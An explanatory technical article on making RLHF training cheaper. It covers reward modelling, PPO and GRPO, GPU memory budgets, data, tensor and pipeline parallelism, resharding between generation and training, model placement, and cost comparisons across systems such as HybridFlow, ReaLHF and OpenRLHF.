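# Making human-feedback reinforcement learning cheaper with parallel training, distributed training and model compression

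## How human-feedback training works and where its costs arise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses and mark the better one. Developers train a separate model to predict these choices, then use its predictions to train the language model. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made the method widely known, and developers still use it as one stage of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

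RLHF requires both computing time and human labour. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it takes much more computing, time and spending on data than simple fine-tuning on written answers. Engineers have tried to lower the computing costs by spreading the work over many processors, spreading it over separate or distant machines, and compressing the models. How much each method can save depends on which parts of a training run use the most time, memory and money.

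Lambert shows the effect of post-training with an unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with no post-training, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model trained with RLHF and other post-training methods, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

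The standard pipeline follows InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, and has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains to reproduce them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Good written answers are slow and expensive to collect, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct form. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

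In the second step, an annotator reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best one. This choice is called a preference label. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer.

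Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at

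$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over all the labelled pairs. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every response would change nothing. The basic formula also assumes that all annotators judge by one common scale. Liu and colleagues list that assumption among the method's statistical weaknesses, since real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

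### The loop of generating, scoring and updating

The third step is reinforcement learning, which needs up to four models at once. The policy, which many papers call the actor, is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of this step. The reward model supplies the scores, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect.

Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, a software system for such runs, divide each turn of the loop into three stages:

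1. Generation: the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. These responses are the rollouts.
2. Preparation: the reward model scores each rollout, the reference model computes how probable it would have found the same text, and the critic estimates the expected reward. Each of them reads the text in a single pass.
3. Training: an optimiser adjusts the weights of the policy and the critic.

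The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the loop repeats. Rollouts quickly lose their usefulness for training because they come from an earlier version of the policy.

The goal of the loop is a high reward with limited drift from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

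Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. For a single rollout, the penalty subtracted from the reward is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without it, training can produce responses that score well but that people dislike, such as the repetitive and overly wordy text that Liu and colleagues mention. This problem is called overoptimisation.

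Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm of early RLHF systems, adds a second brake, on the size of each update. For each token $y_t$ it computes the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. Such ratios are also called importance weights. PPO then maximises the average of

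$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, another training system, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. With that setting, a token with a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective once its probability has risen by 20%. The ratio lets developers make several small updates from one batch of rollouts, but PPO remains expensive. Liu and colleagues trace the expense to the repeated sampling, the policy updates and the estimation of expected reward.

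Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of four responses earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Removing the critic saves computation, but the model must now generate several responses to every prompt.

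GRPO became prominent through DeepSeek's mathematical and reasoning models, where a program could check the final answer. A reward from such a check, called a verifiable reward, needs neither preference labels nor a reward model. Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards and rewards based on human preferences as complementary, because a program can check a sum or a piece of code but can't measure helpfulness, safety or tone. GRPO works with either kind, so a faster training loop for checked answers may also speed up RLHF, but its overall cost doesn't include the human labels that RLHF needs.

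### The memory four models need

A trained weight takes up far more memory than a frozen one. In a common recipe each trained weight needs 2 bytes for its working value, 2 for its gradient (the direction of the next correction), 4 for a more precise master copy and 8 for two running averages that the Adam optimiser maintains, 16 bytes in all. A frozen weight needs only its 2-byte value. For four models of 7 billion weights each:

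| Model | State | Bytes per weight | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 252 GB |

Many of the published measurements used Nvidia's A100 graphics processor (GPU), whose larger version has 80 GB of memory. Four of the larger version could only just store these models, before counting the intermediate results that training and generation produce. GRPO has no critic, which reduces the total to 140 GB.

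The four models can differ in size. In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Microsoft's RLHF system, Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) paired a policy of 13 billion weights with a reward model of only 350 million. Sheng and colleagues describe the opposite, a policy of 7 billion weights trained alongside a critic and a reward model of 70 billion each. By the same count, that critic alone would take 1,120 GB of memory. The models also have to exchange data on every turn of the loop. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the PPO pipeline as computationally brittle because it must keep all four models synchronised.

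### Four meanings of "cheaper"

Claims of "cheaper" training may refer to any of four quantities. The first is arithmetic, the number of additions and multiplications a run performs. The second is GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they are in use, whether calculating or waiting. The third is wall-clock time, the time from the start of a run to its end. The fourth is money, which depends on GPU-hours and their price.

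Estimates by Yao and colleagues show how far these can diverge. They used measured speeds to calculate how long the reinforcement learning step would take on 8 and on 64 rented A100 processors, each with 80 GB of memory. Each estimate covers one pass over about 132,000 prompts of 256 tokens, with 256-token responses scored by a learned reward model. The GPU-hours below are their times multiplied by the number of processors.

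| Weights in the policy | On 8 GPUs | On 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 9 hours, 72 GPU-hours, 290 dollars | 1.25 hours, 80 GPU-hours, 320 dollars |
| 30 billion | 18 hours, 144 GPU-hours, 580 dollars | 4 hours, 256 GPU-hours, 1,024 dollars |
| 66 billion | 2.1 days, 403 GPU-hours, 1,620 dollars | 7.5 hours, 480 GPU-hours, 1,920 dollars |

The larger cluster would finish the 13-billion-weight run about seven times as fast, at a 10% higher cost. It would finish the 30-billion-weight run 4.5 times as fast, at a 77% higher cost. The basic arithmetic for each run is the same in both columns because the model and the text don't change.

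The cost of training can also fall by more than its running time. *RLHFless* (2026), a system that rents processors only while there is work for them, ran up to 1.35 times as fast as a stripped-down version of itself and cost up to 44.8% less. On a fixed set of processors, a 1.35-fold speed-up would have cut the bill by only 26%, but releasing idle processors can save money without shortening the run. The test workloads included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose answers a program can check, so the figures measure computing and don't cover the cost of labels.

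A simple budget for RLHF has two terms:

$$\text{cost} = (\text{labels} \times \text{price per label}) + (\text{GPU-hours} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}).$$

The formula omits engineers' salaries, the cost of written demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and wall-clock time, although a team may highly value getting each result in a day instead of a week. The prices from Yao and colleagues work out to about 4 dollars per GPU-hour and cover only the second term.

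Fitting the reward model accounts for very little of that second term. In another run by Yao and colleagues, with a 13-billion-weight policy on eight smaller A100s, supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours, the reward model 15 minutes and the reinforcement learning 10.8 hours. Human judgements are expensive to collect, but fitting the reward model to them took under 2% of the computing time. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists two main difficulties: the cost and operational complexity of collecting the data, and the need for labels on responses from the model being trained.

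### Why generation takes most of the time

Within the reinforcement learning step, generation accounts for a small part of the arithmetic but, in most measurements, about half of the time or more. Yao and colleagues put generation at roughly 20% of the computation in their set-up, and a rough count gives the same figure. If one pass of the model over the full 512 tokens of prompt and response is one unit of arithmetic, generation takes about one unit, the reference model's pass takes another, and an update takes about three, because the backward pass that computes the gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Generation is therefore about one unit in five, ignoring the much smaller reward model and critic.

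Generating responses is slow because the policy writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. A response of 256 tokens therefore takes 256 successive passes through the model, and on every pass the processor has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory. For a model of 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each, that is 14 GB per token. An A100 can move about 2,000 GB per second, so fetching the weights takes about 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token would take less than a twentieth of a millisecond at the processor's top speed. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units, therefore limits the speed of generation. Updates avoid this limit because the whole text already exists, so the processor can work on all 512 tokens each time it fetches the weights.

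Generating many responses at once increases throughput because they share each fetch of the weights. In *RLHFSpec*, a system for faster generation, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,453 tokens per second on an instance generating 24 responses and 103 on an instance with one response left.

Two things keep batches small. Each unfinished response needs its own cache of intermediate results, which must share memory with the models. Hu and colleagues criticise earlier systems for putting all four models on the same processors, which leaves too little memory for large batches. Responses also differ greatly in length. In a collection of a million real conversations that Wang and colleagues examined, the median response had 378 tokens, while one in twenty had more than about 1,370. Towards the end of each round, only a few long responses are still unfinished, so the processors run at a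 fraction of their capacity.

Published measurements of the time share vary with the set-up. All of those below concern RLHF with a learned reward model.

| Source | Setting | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | policy of 1.3 billion weights | generation: more than half |
| Hu and colleagues, profile | Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, A100 | generation: 80% |
| Hu and colleagues, benchmark of OpenRLHF | Llama 2 with 7 to 70 billion weights, 16 or 32 A800s | generation: 47 to 61% |
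| Hu and colleagues, benchmark of a tuned DeepSpeed-Chat | the same models and processors | generation: 33 to 75% |
| Sheng and colleagues | HybridFlow | policy generation and policy training together: 58.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | loop with four models | generation: over 68.4% |

The ranges in the two benchmark rows are calculated from the seconds that Hu and colleagues list for each stage. Their 80% figure is the strongest argument for faster generation, but the shares in their own benchmarks are lower, probably because those runs already used fast generation software. The lowest share, 33%, is for the 70-billion-weight model on DeepSpeed-Chat, where scoring and training were also slow. The 58.9% from Sheng and colleagues is not comparable with the other figures because it includes the policy's updates, so generation alone must have taken a smaller share.

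These shares matter because they limit what any improvement to a single stage can achieve. Amdahl's law, a standard rule of computer engineering, gives the limit. If a stage takes a fraction $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole run speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If generation takes 80% of a run's time, doubling its speed gives an overall speedup of $S = 1/(0.2 + 0.4) \approx 1.67$. Even instantaneous generation would make that run only five times as fast. If generation takes half the time, as it did for the largest model in the OpenRLHF benchmark, doubling its speed makes the run 1.33 times as fast, and the maximum possible speedup is 2.

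### What the three remedies could reduce

The three remedies come from partly separate lines of research. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation, names parallelism and distributed learning among the routes to efficient reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, suggests saving resources in supervised fine-tuning through quantisation (storing or computing numbers in fewer bits) and in reinforcement learning by generating fewer or partial rollouts. Applied together to RLHF, the three remedies would save in different ways. Spreading a run over many processors shortens the wall-clock time, but it lowers GPU-hours only if it also removes waiting or uses memory better. Spreading it over distant machines can lower the price per GPU-hour if those machines are cheap or would otherwise stand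 idle, though slow connections between them may raise the number of hours. Compression can reduce GPU-hours, since smaller weights take less time to fetch, and it can let a run fit on fewer or less expensive processors. All three affect the computing part of the budget and leave the number and price of labels unchanged.

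## Splitting the models and stages across processors

Training a model with 7 billion weights takes about 112 GB of memory, but the larger version of the A100 processor has 80 GB. Developers therefore have to split even a modest model across several processors, and RLHF adds up to three more models. The standard ways of splitting a model come from ordinary language-model training, where one model repeats one kind of step. In RLHF, the policy alternates between generating text and learning from it, and each task runs fastest with a different split.

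### Dividing the batch, the layers and the memory

Data parallelism gives every processor a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. With eight processors and 1,024 responses, each processor computes gradients from 128 responses. The processors then average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, so every copy makes the same update. The method is simple but wastes memory, because all eight processors store the same 112 GB.

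The Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) removes this duplication. Each processor keeps only its own slice of the training data structures, and developers choose how many of them to slice. For a model of 7 billion weights on eight processors, using the count of 16 bytes per weight, the memory each processor needs falls as follows:

| What the eight processors divide among themselves | Memory per processor |
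|---|---|
| Nothing (plain data parallelism) | 112 GB |
| Optimiser states: the precise master copy and Adam's averages | 38.5 GB |
| Optimiser states and gradients | 26.3 GB |
| Optimiser states, gradients and weights (ZeRO-3) | 14 GB |

The more a model is split, the more the processors must communicate. Under ZeRO-3, for example, no processor holds a complete layer, so each must collect a layer's missing pieces from the others just before computing it.

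Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer and leaves the pieces where they are. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a function $f$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix $B$. If developers cut $A$ into two halves by columns and $B$ into two halves by rows, then

$$f(XA)\,B = f(XA_1)\,B_1 + f(XA_2)\,B_2.$$

One processor computes the first term, another computes the second, and an all-reduce adds them. Every layer needs this exchange, so tensor parallelism depends on fast links. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training* that connections between machines are 3 to 24 times slower than those inside one machine. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a single machine.

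Pipeline parallelism gives each processor a run of consecutive layers, and each processor passes its results to the next. This requires less communication, but processors have to wait for work to reach them. With four stages and one undivided batch, each processor works a quarter of the time. If developers cut the batch into twelve pieces, a processor can start on the second piece while the next processor handles the first. Each processor then works 12 of every 15 time slots.

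Large runs combine the three methods. Multiplying the number of pipeline stages, tensor shards and copies gives the number of processors. For example, two stages, eight shards and four copies use 64 processors.

### Why generation needs a different split

Training needs 16 bytes of memory per weight and does heavy arithmetic on whole texts, so it benefits from having many processors work on each copy of the model. Generation needs only the 2-byte weights and a cache for each unfinished response, so a model of 7 billion weights fits on one processor. Splitting that model across eight processors makes them exchange data in every layer for every token. It also leaves the eight processors with one copy to answer all the prompts, when eight copies could each answer an eighth of them.

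ZeRO-3 is especially poorly suited to generation. With eight processors, each holds 1.75 GB of the 14 GB of weights and would have to collect the other 12.25 GB for every token. That takes about 40 milliseconds over a link that carries 300 GB per second in each direction, whereas reading all 14 GB from a processor's own memory takes about 7 milliseconds. DeepSpeed-Chat avoids the repeated transfers by collecting the weights once per round and generating with tensor parallelism, then returns to ZeRO for the update.

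Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *REALHF*, timed a Llama model of 7 billion weights on eight processors under two extreme splits. With eight pipeline stages, generation took 29.8 seconds and training took 6.3. With eight tensor shards, generation took 37.1 seconds and training took 5.5. Using pipeline stages for generation and tensor shards for training would take 35.3 seconds, not counting the time needed to switch. That is 17% less than using tensor shards for both, but only 2% less than using pipeline stages for both, so switching would have to take less than 0.8 seconds to save time over pipeline stages alone.

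Generation can be fastest with an intermediate number of shards. Sheng and colleagues trained on 16 processors with two copies of the policy, each split into eight tensor shards, and varied the number of shards only for generation. For a model with 7 billion weights, using two shards per copy instead of eight cut generation time by 60.3%. For 13 billion weights, four shards worked best and cut it by 36.4%. Using even fewer shards brought no further gain because each processor then had to hold a larger cache.

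### One resharding, step by step

Changing how a model is split across processors means moving weights between them in every iteration of the loop. HybridFlow, a system by Sheng and colleagues, groups processors in a way that reduces this traffic.

In an example with eight processors, the policy's weights are divided into four quarters, A, B, C and D. During training, processors 1 to 4 hold one quarter each, in that order, and processors 5 to 8 hold a second copy in the same order. Generation requires four copies, each split between two processors, so every processor must hold half of the weights.

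The obvious grouping pairs neighbours, with A and B on processor 1 and C and D on processor 2. Processor 2 trained with B, which it now doesn't need for generation but must keep for the next update. Processors 3, 6 and 7 have the same problem. HybridFlow pairs processor 1 with processor 3 instead, and processor 2 with processor 4. One turn of the loop then runs like this:

1. Processors 1 and 2 send each other A and B, so both hold the first half of the weights. Processors 3 and 4 do the same with C and D, and processors 5 to 8 repeat the pattern.
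2. The four copies each take a quarter of the prompts and write responses.
3. Processors that swapped weights now swap their responses, because they will train on the same texts.
4. Each processor drops the quarter it borrowed.
5. The policy learns from the responses under the original training split, and the new weights go through step 1 again.

In general, if the weights take up $M$ bytes, training cuts each copy into $k$ pieces and generation cuts it into $k_g$, each processor has to receive

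$$M\left(\frac{1}{k_g} - \frac{1}{k}\right),$$

which is the share it needs for generation minus the share it already has. Here that is one half minus one quarter. For a model of 7 billion weights, or 14 GB, the formulas that Sheng and colleagues give for three designs work out as follows:

| Design | Weights each processor receives | Most weights in its memory at once | Extra weights it must keep |
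|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 12.25 GB | 14 GB | 1.75 GB |
| HybridFlow, neighbours paired | 10.5 GB | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| HybridFlow, final design | 3.5 GB | 7 GB | none |

At 70 billion weights the full model takes up 140 GB, so a design that gathers all the weights has to do so layer by layer to avoid running out of memory. HybridFlow cut the transition time by an average of 55.2%, or 11.7 seconds. The largest cut, for the 70-billion-weight model, was 89.1%, or 78.2 seconds, which implies a fall from about 88 seconds to under 10. That cut was measured against OpenRLHF, which keeps separate copies of the policy for training and generation and must send the new weights from one to the other. The largest cut against DeepSpeed-Chat was 71.2%.

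How much this matters to a whole run is less certain. Sheng and colleagues cite a case in which moving a 70-billion-weight policy between separate processors took up to 36.4% of the loop's time. In the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, the same kind of transfer took 112 of 4,489 seconds, or 2.5%, in their own system, OpenRLHF. Resharding took 11% in the tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat they also tested. The shorter a run's generation and training stages are, the more it may gain from a faster transition.

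### Where to put the four models

Developers also have to decide which models share processors. Four models can form 15 different groupings, and most systems before HybridFlow supported only one:

- DeepSpeed-Chat puts all four models on every processor. They take turns, so no processor has to wait for another model's results, but they compete for memory, and each model's work involves communication across the whole cluster.
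- OpenRLHF normally gives each model its own processors, with a further group for generation. Models that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, but most of the cluster waits during generation.
- NeMo-Aligner, Nvidia's system, uses two groups, one for the policy and reference model and one for the critic and reward model.

Training can be faster overall even when some processors sit idle. For models of 7 billion weights, Hu and colleagues assigned 4 of 16 processors to generation, which took 263 of the 471 seconds. The other 12 were idle during that time, so at least 42% of the GPU-hours went unused. OpenRLHF still finished 1.82 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, which used all 16 throughout. OpenRLHF's training stage was slower, at 171 seconds against 126, but its generation took less than half as long. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to faster generation software and to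 larger batches, which fit in memory because they didn't have to split and offload the models so heavily.

To choose among groupings, HybridFlow estimates the time for one turn of the loop as

$$T = \sum_{\text{stages } s}\; \max_{\text{groups } g}\; \sum_{\text{models } m \text{ in } g} t_{m,s},$$

where $t_{m,s}$ is the time model $m$ needs in stage $s$. Models in one group work in turn, so their times add up. Groups work side by side, so only the slowest one counts. The system tries the possible groupings, processor allocations and splits on a simulator before training begins, which takes half an hour at most.

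Putting the policy and the critic on separate processors becomes attractive once a cluster is so large that giving a single model more processors barely speeds it up. Suppose each model needs 10 seconds for an update on 16 processors, so that updating them in turn takes 20 seconds. If each gets eight processors and takes exactly twice as long, they finish together after 20 seconds and separation saves no time. But 16 processors are rarely twice as fast as eight, because communication increases with the number of processors. If each update takes 16 seconds on eight processors, separation saves 4 seconds, although the policy then has only half the cluster for generation.

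The measurements by Sheng and colleagues fit this reasoning. The fastest placement changed with the size of the cluster:

| Weights in the models | Up to 64 processors | 96 processors | 128 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion in all four | all together | two groups | each alone: 64 for the policy, 32 for the critic, 16 each for the others |
| 34 billion in all four | all together | two groups | two groups |
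| 13 billion in policy and reference, 70 billion in critic and reward | all together | two groups | critic alone on 64, the others together on 64 |

The best placement also depends on how each model is split. Xiao and colleagues tested a two-group placement in their system, FlexRLHF, on 16 processors, using ZeRO-3 for the larger models. For models of 65 billion weights, throughput was 71% higher than with DeepSpeed-Chat because each model stayed within one machine and avoided the slow links. For models of 7 billion weights, the same placement cut throughput by 43%. FlexRLHF's other placement keeps extra copies of the policy and critic on separate processors solely for inference, so that generation can use its own split and software.

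ReaLHF, a system by Mei and colleagues, divides one turn of the loop into six jobs: generation by the policy, three scoring passes and two updates. It gives each job its own processors and its own split, and moves the weights between jobs instead of keeping them in a fixed place. On 64 processors there are more than $10^{16}$ possible plans, too many to try. The system starts from a plausible plan, changes one job at random, and always accepts a plan with a shorter estimated running time. It sometimes accepts a worse one so that the search doesn't stop at the first decent plan. For a policy of 7 billion weights and a critic of 70 billion, the search gave 8 processors to the policy and 56 to the critic. Moving the weights took 2.2% of GPU time on average.

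### Multiples against weak baselines

Published speed-ups for these systems range from a few per cent to more than twenty-fold. All the comparisons below involve learned reward models, so they concern RLHF proper, but they measure speed, not human judgements of the responses. The FlexRLHF rows are ratios of its published throughputs. Xiao and colleagues count only the increase over the baseline, so their reported maximum of 11 times corresponds to a ratio of about 12.

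| System | Compared with | Throughput as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | DeepSpeed-Chat, tuned | 1.82 to 2.5 |
| FlexRLHF, separate inference copies | DeepSpeed-Chat | 4.8 to 12.4 |
| FlexRLHF, reward and reference models apart | trlX, an open-source library | up to 12.3 |
| ReaLHF | DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF | 2.0 to 10.6 |
| ReaLHF | an ordinary fixed plan in the same system | 1.26 on average |
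| HybridFlow, PPO | OpenRLHF | 3.25 on average, up to 5.93 |
| HybridFlow, PPO | DeepSpeed-Chat | 3.67 on average, up to 7.84 |
| HybridFlow, PPO | NeMo-Aligner | 12.52 on average, up to 20.57 |

HybridFlow's speedups across three algorithms range from 1.53 to 20.57 times. The lowest was against OpenRLHF, with models of 7 billion weights on 128 processors. The highest was against NeMo-Aligner and is mostly due to that system's lack, at the time, of a cache of earlier results for generating text. Without the cache, NeMo-Aligner had to repeat work that other systems did once, and it spent up to 81.2% of its time on generation.

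The comparison with trlX has a similar flaw, because trlX kept its reward model on one processor however large the cluster was. When Xiao and colleagues went from 8 to 32 processors, trlX's throughput rose from 6.2 to 8.9 samples per second, while FlexRLHF's rose from 27 to 109. Most of FlexRLHF's speedup over trlX therefore comes from avoiding a bottleneck that any other placement of the reward model would also have removed.

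Mei and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they also ran a conventional plan in their own system, with tensor parallelism within each machine and pipeline parallelism between machines. They estimated the time for 1,600 iterations of the training loop with a policy and critic of 70 billion weights on 128 processors. DeepSpeed-Chat would take 141.5 hours, OpenRLHF 152.8, the conventional plan 21.2 and the plan found by search 17.0. The plan found by search is therefore 8.3 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. Better software and a well-known split account for a factor of 6.7, and the new idea, reallocating weights between jobs, adds a factor of 1.25.

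Multiplying speedups from different papers can give misleading results. OpenRLHF ran 2.3 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat at 70 billion weights, and HybridFlow averaged 3.25 times the speed of OpenRLHF, which would make HybridFlow about 7.5 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. But when Sheng and colleagues compared the two directly, HybridFlow was 3.67 times as fast on average. Mei and colleagues even estimated that OpenRLHF was slightly slower than DeepSpeed-Chat. The ranking changes with the software version, the response length, the number of processors and how carefully the researchers tuned the rival system. The gains also overlap, because several of these systems speed up the same slow generation stage.

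### What more processors buy

Speed-ups on a fixed set of processors lower the bill in proportion. A run with 3.67 times the throughput costs 27% as much, and ReaLHF's searched plan would cost 20% less than the conventional one. Adding processors is a different matter. If a run moves from $N_1$ to $N_2$ processors at the same hourly price and finishes $S$ times as fast, its bill changes by a factor of

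$$\frac{N_2/N_1}{S}.$$

The bill falls only if the speed-up exceeds the increase in processors.

DeepSpeed-Chat's 2023 price tables show the usual result, although they date from an earlier period of RLHF and cover Meta's OPT models with short responses. For the model with 13 billion weights, going from 8 processors to 64 cut the time from 9 hours to 1.25 and added 30 dollars to the cost, or about 4 dollars per hour saved. For the model with 30 billion weights, the same change cut the time from 18 hours to 4 and added 444 dollars, or about 32 dollars per hour saved. The larger cluster also made bigger models practical. Yao and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion weights would take 20 hours and cost 5,120 dollars on 64 processors, the only cluster size for which they priced it.

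They explain the scaling by memory and batch size. With few processors, each stores a large slice of the models and has little room for responses. Adding processors shrinks the slices and leaves room for larger batches on each processor, so every processor works more efficiently and speed can rise faster than cost. But their recipe was limited to 1,024 prompt-and-response pairs per step. Once the processors have room for all of them, adding more only gives each one less to do. The cheapest cluster is the one at which adding processors stops enlarging each one's batch and starts shrinking it. This doesn't explain everything in the tables, since the 13-billion-weight model, which needed extra memory least, scaled better than the 30-billion-weight one.

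Xiao and colleagues observed both effects when they moved DeepSpeed-Chat from one machine to two. The last column is calculated from their throughputs, assuming a constant price per processor.

| Weights in each model | Samples per second on 8 processors | On 16 processors | Change in cost per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 16.12 | 32.15 | almost none |
| 13 billion | 7.32 | 15.35 | 5% lower |
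| 33 billion | 0.69 | 0.64 | 116% higher |
| 65 billion | out of memory | 0.14 | not applicable |

The 33-billion-weight model ran more slowly on twice the hardware, because ZeRO-3 now had to send weights over the slower link between machines. Better software reduces such losses but doesn't remove them. In Sheng and colleagues' tests across model sizes and algorithms, HybridFlow on the largest cluster kept 66.8% of the efficiency per processor it had on the smallest workable one, so the same work took about 50% more processor time.

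Buying more memory per processor can be better value than buying more processors. In the tables by Yao and colleagues, eight A100s with 40 GB each took 1.85 days to train a model with 30 billion weights, while eight with 80 GB took 18 hours. Training on the 80 GB version was therefore cheaper unless it cost about 2.5 times as much to rent. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 40 GB processors took only 1.2 times as long as the 80 GB ones, because they already had enough memory.

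Adding older processors can speed up training, but it saves money only if they cost very little. Xiao and colleagues added eight spare V100s, an older Nvidia processor, to eight A100s and ran the reference and reward models on them. Throughput for models of 33 billion weights rose by 14%. At market prices, this saves money only if the eight V100s cost less than about a seventh as much as the eight A100s. A team that already owns idle V100s pays little more than the electricity to run them.

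### When a few long responses hold up the batch

HybridFlow's benchmark forced every response to 1,024 tokens, so it did not capture a large source of waste in ordinary runs, where processors wait for the longest responses to finish. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this waste in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, using Llama 3.1 8B on eight A40 processors. Only one response was still being generated for 46 to 82% of the generation stage, depending on the maximum length. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the arithmetic each processor performed per second fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier rate.

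The best split changes as the batch empties. With 128 responses in progress, going from two tensor shards to eight raised the time per token from 24.4 to 30.9 milliseconds, because communication outweighed the gain. With one response left, the same change cut it from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds, because each processor had fewer weights to read. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a system, PAT, that starts with few shards and many copies and switches to more shards during the round. It switches when

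$$T_{\text{current split}} > T_{\text{new split}} + T_{\text{switch}},$$

where the first two terms are predictions of the remaining generation time, based on about ten minutes of measurements before training.

To switch, PAT must reshard the weights and restore the cached results of the unfinished responses. It either moves each cache or recomputes it from the text, whichever should be faster. In one test on the A40s, with nine responses left, switching took 5.5 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for restarting the generation software. At the speeds above, when only one response remains, a 5.5-second switch saves time only if that response has more than about 960 tokens left to generate.

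On eight H100 processors with a limit of 24,000 tokens, switching shortened the generation stage by 34.6%, from 134.3 to 87.9 seconds, and the full training step from 172.5 to 125.6 seconds. On one machine with the slower A40s, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.05 to 1.27 times. The baseline was a strong one, VeRL (the open-source release of HybridFlow) with the best fixed split for each setting. But Zhao and colleagues averaged only over steps in which at least one response reached the maximum length, which is where switching helps most. They also trained with GRPO on reasoning problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, not on human preferences. RLHF on ordinary conversation may gain less because its responses are shorter.

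### Paying only for busy processors

PAT gives waiting processors work to do, but a team can also stop paying for them. *RLHFless* does this with serverless computing, in which a provider rents out processors for single tasks. It runs several workers, each with a copy of the policy on two or four processors.

Most of the opportunity to release workers early comes from sorting prompts by expected response length. Suppose three workers each generate three responses in parallel, and of the nine responses, three take one minute, three take two minutes and three take three minutes. If every worker gets one response of each length, all three run for three minutes, using nine worker-minutes in total. If the responses are sorted by length, the workers run for one, two and three minutes, using six in total. The stage still takes three minutes but uses a third less processor time.

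The system predicts response lengths from the previous pass over the same prompts. In a test on school maths problems, about 70% of responses changed in length by no more than 50 tokens from one pass to the next. When 70% of a worker's responses are done, the system can move the rest to free places on other workers. It also processes each prompt once and shares the result among all the responses to it. In one GRPO run with four responses per prompt, processing the same prompts repeatedly had taken about 22% of GPU time.

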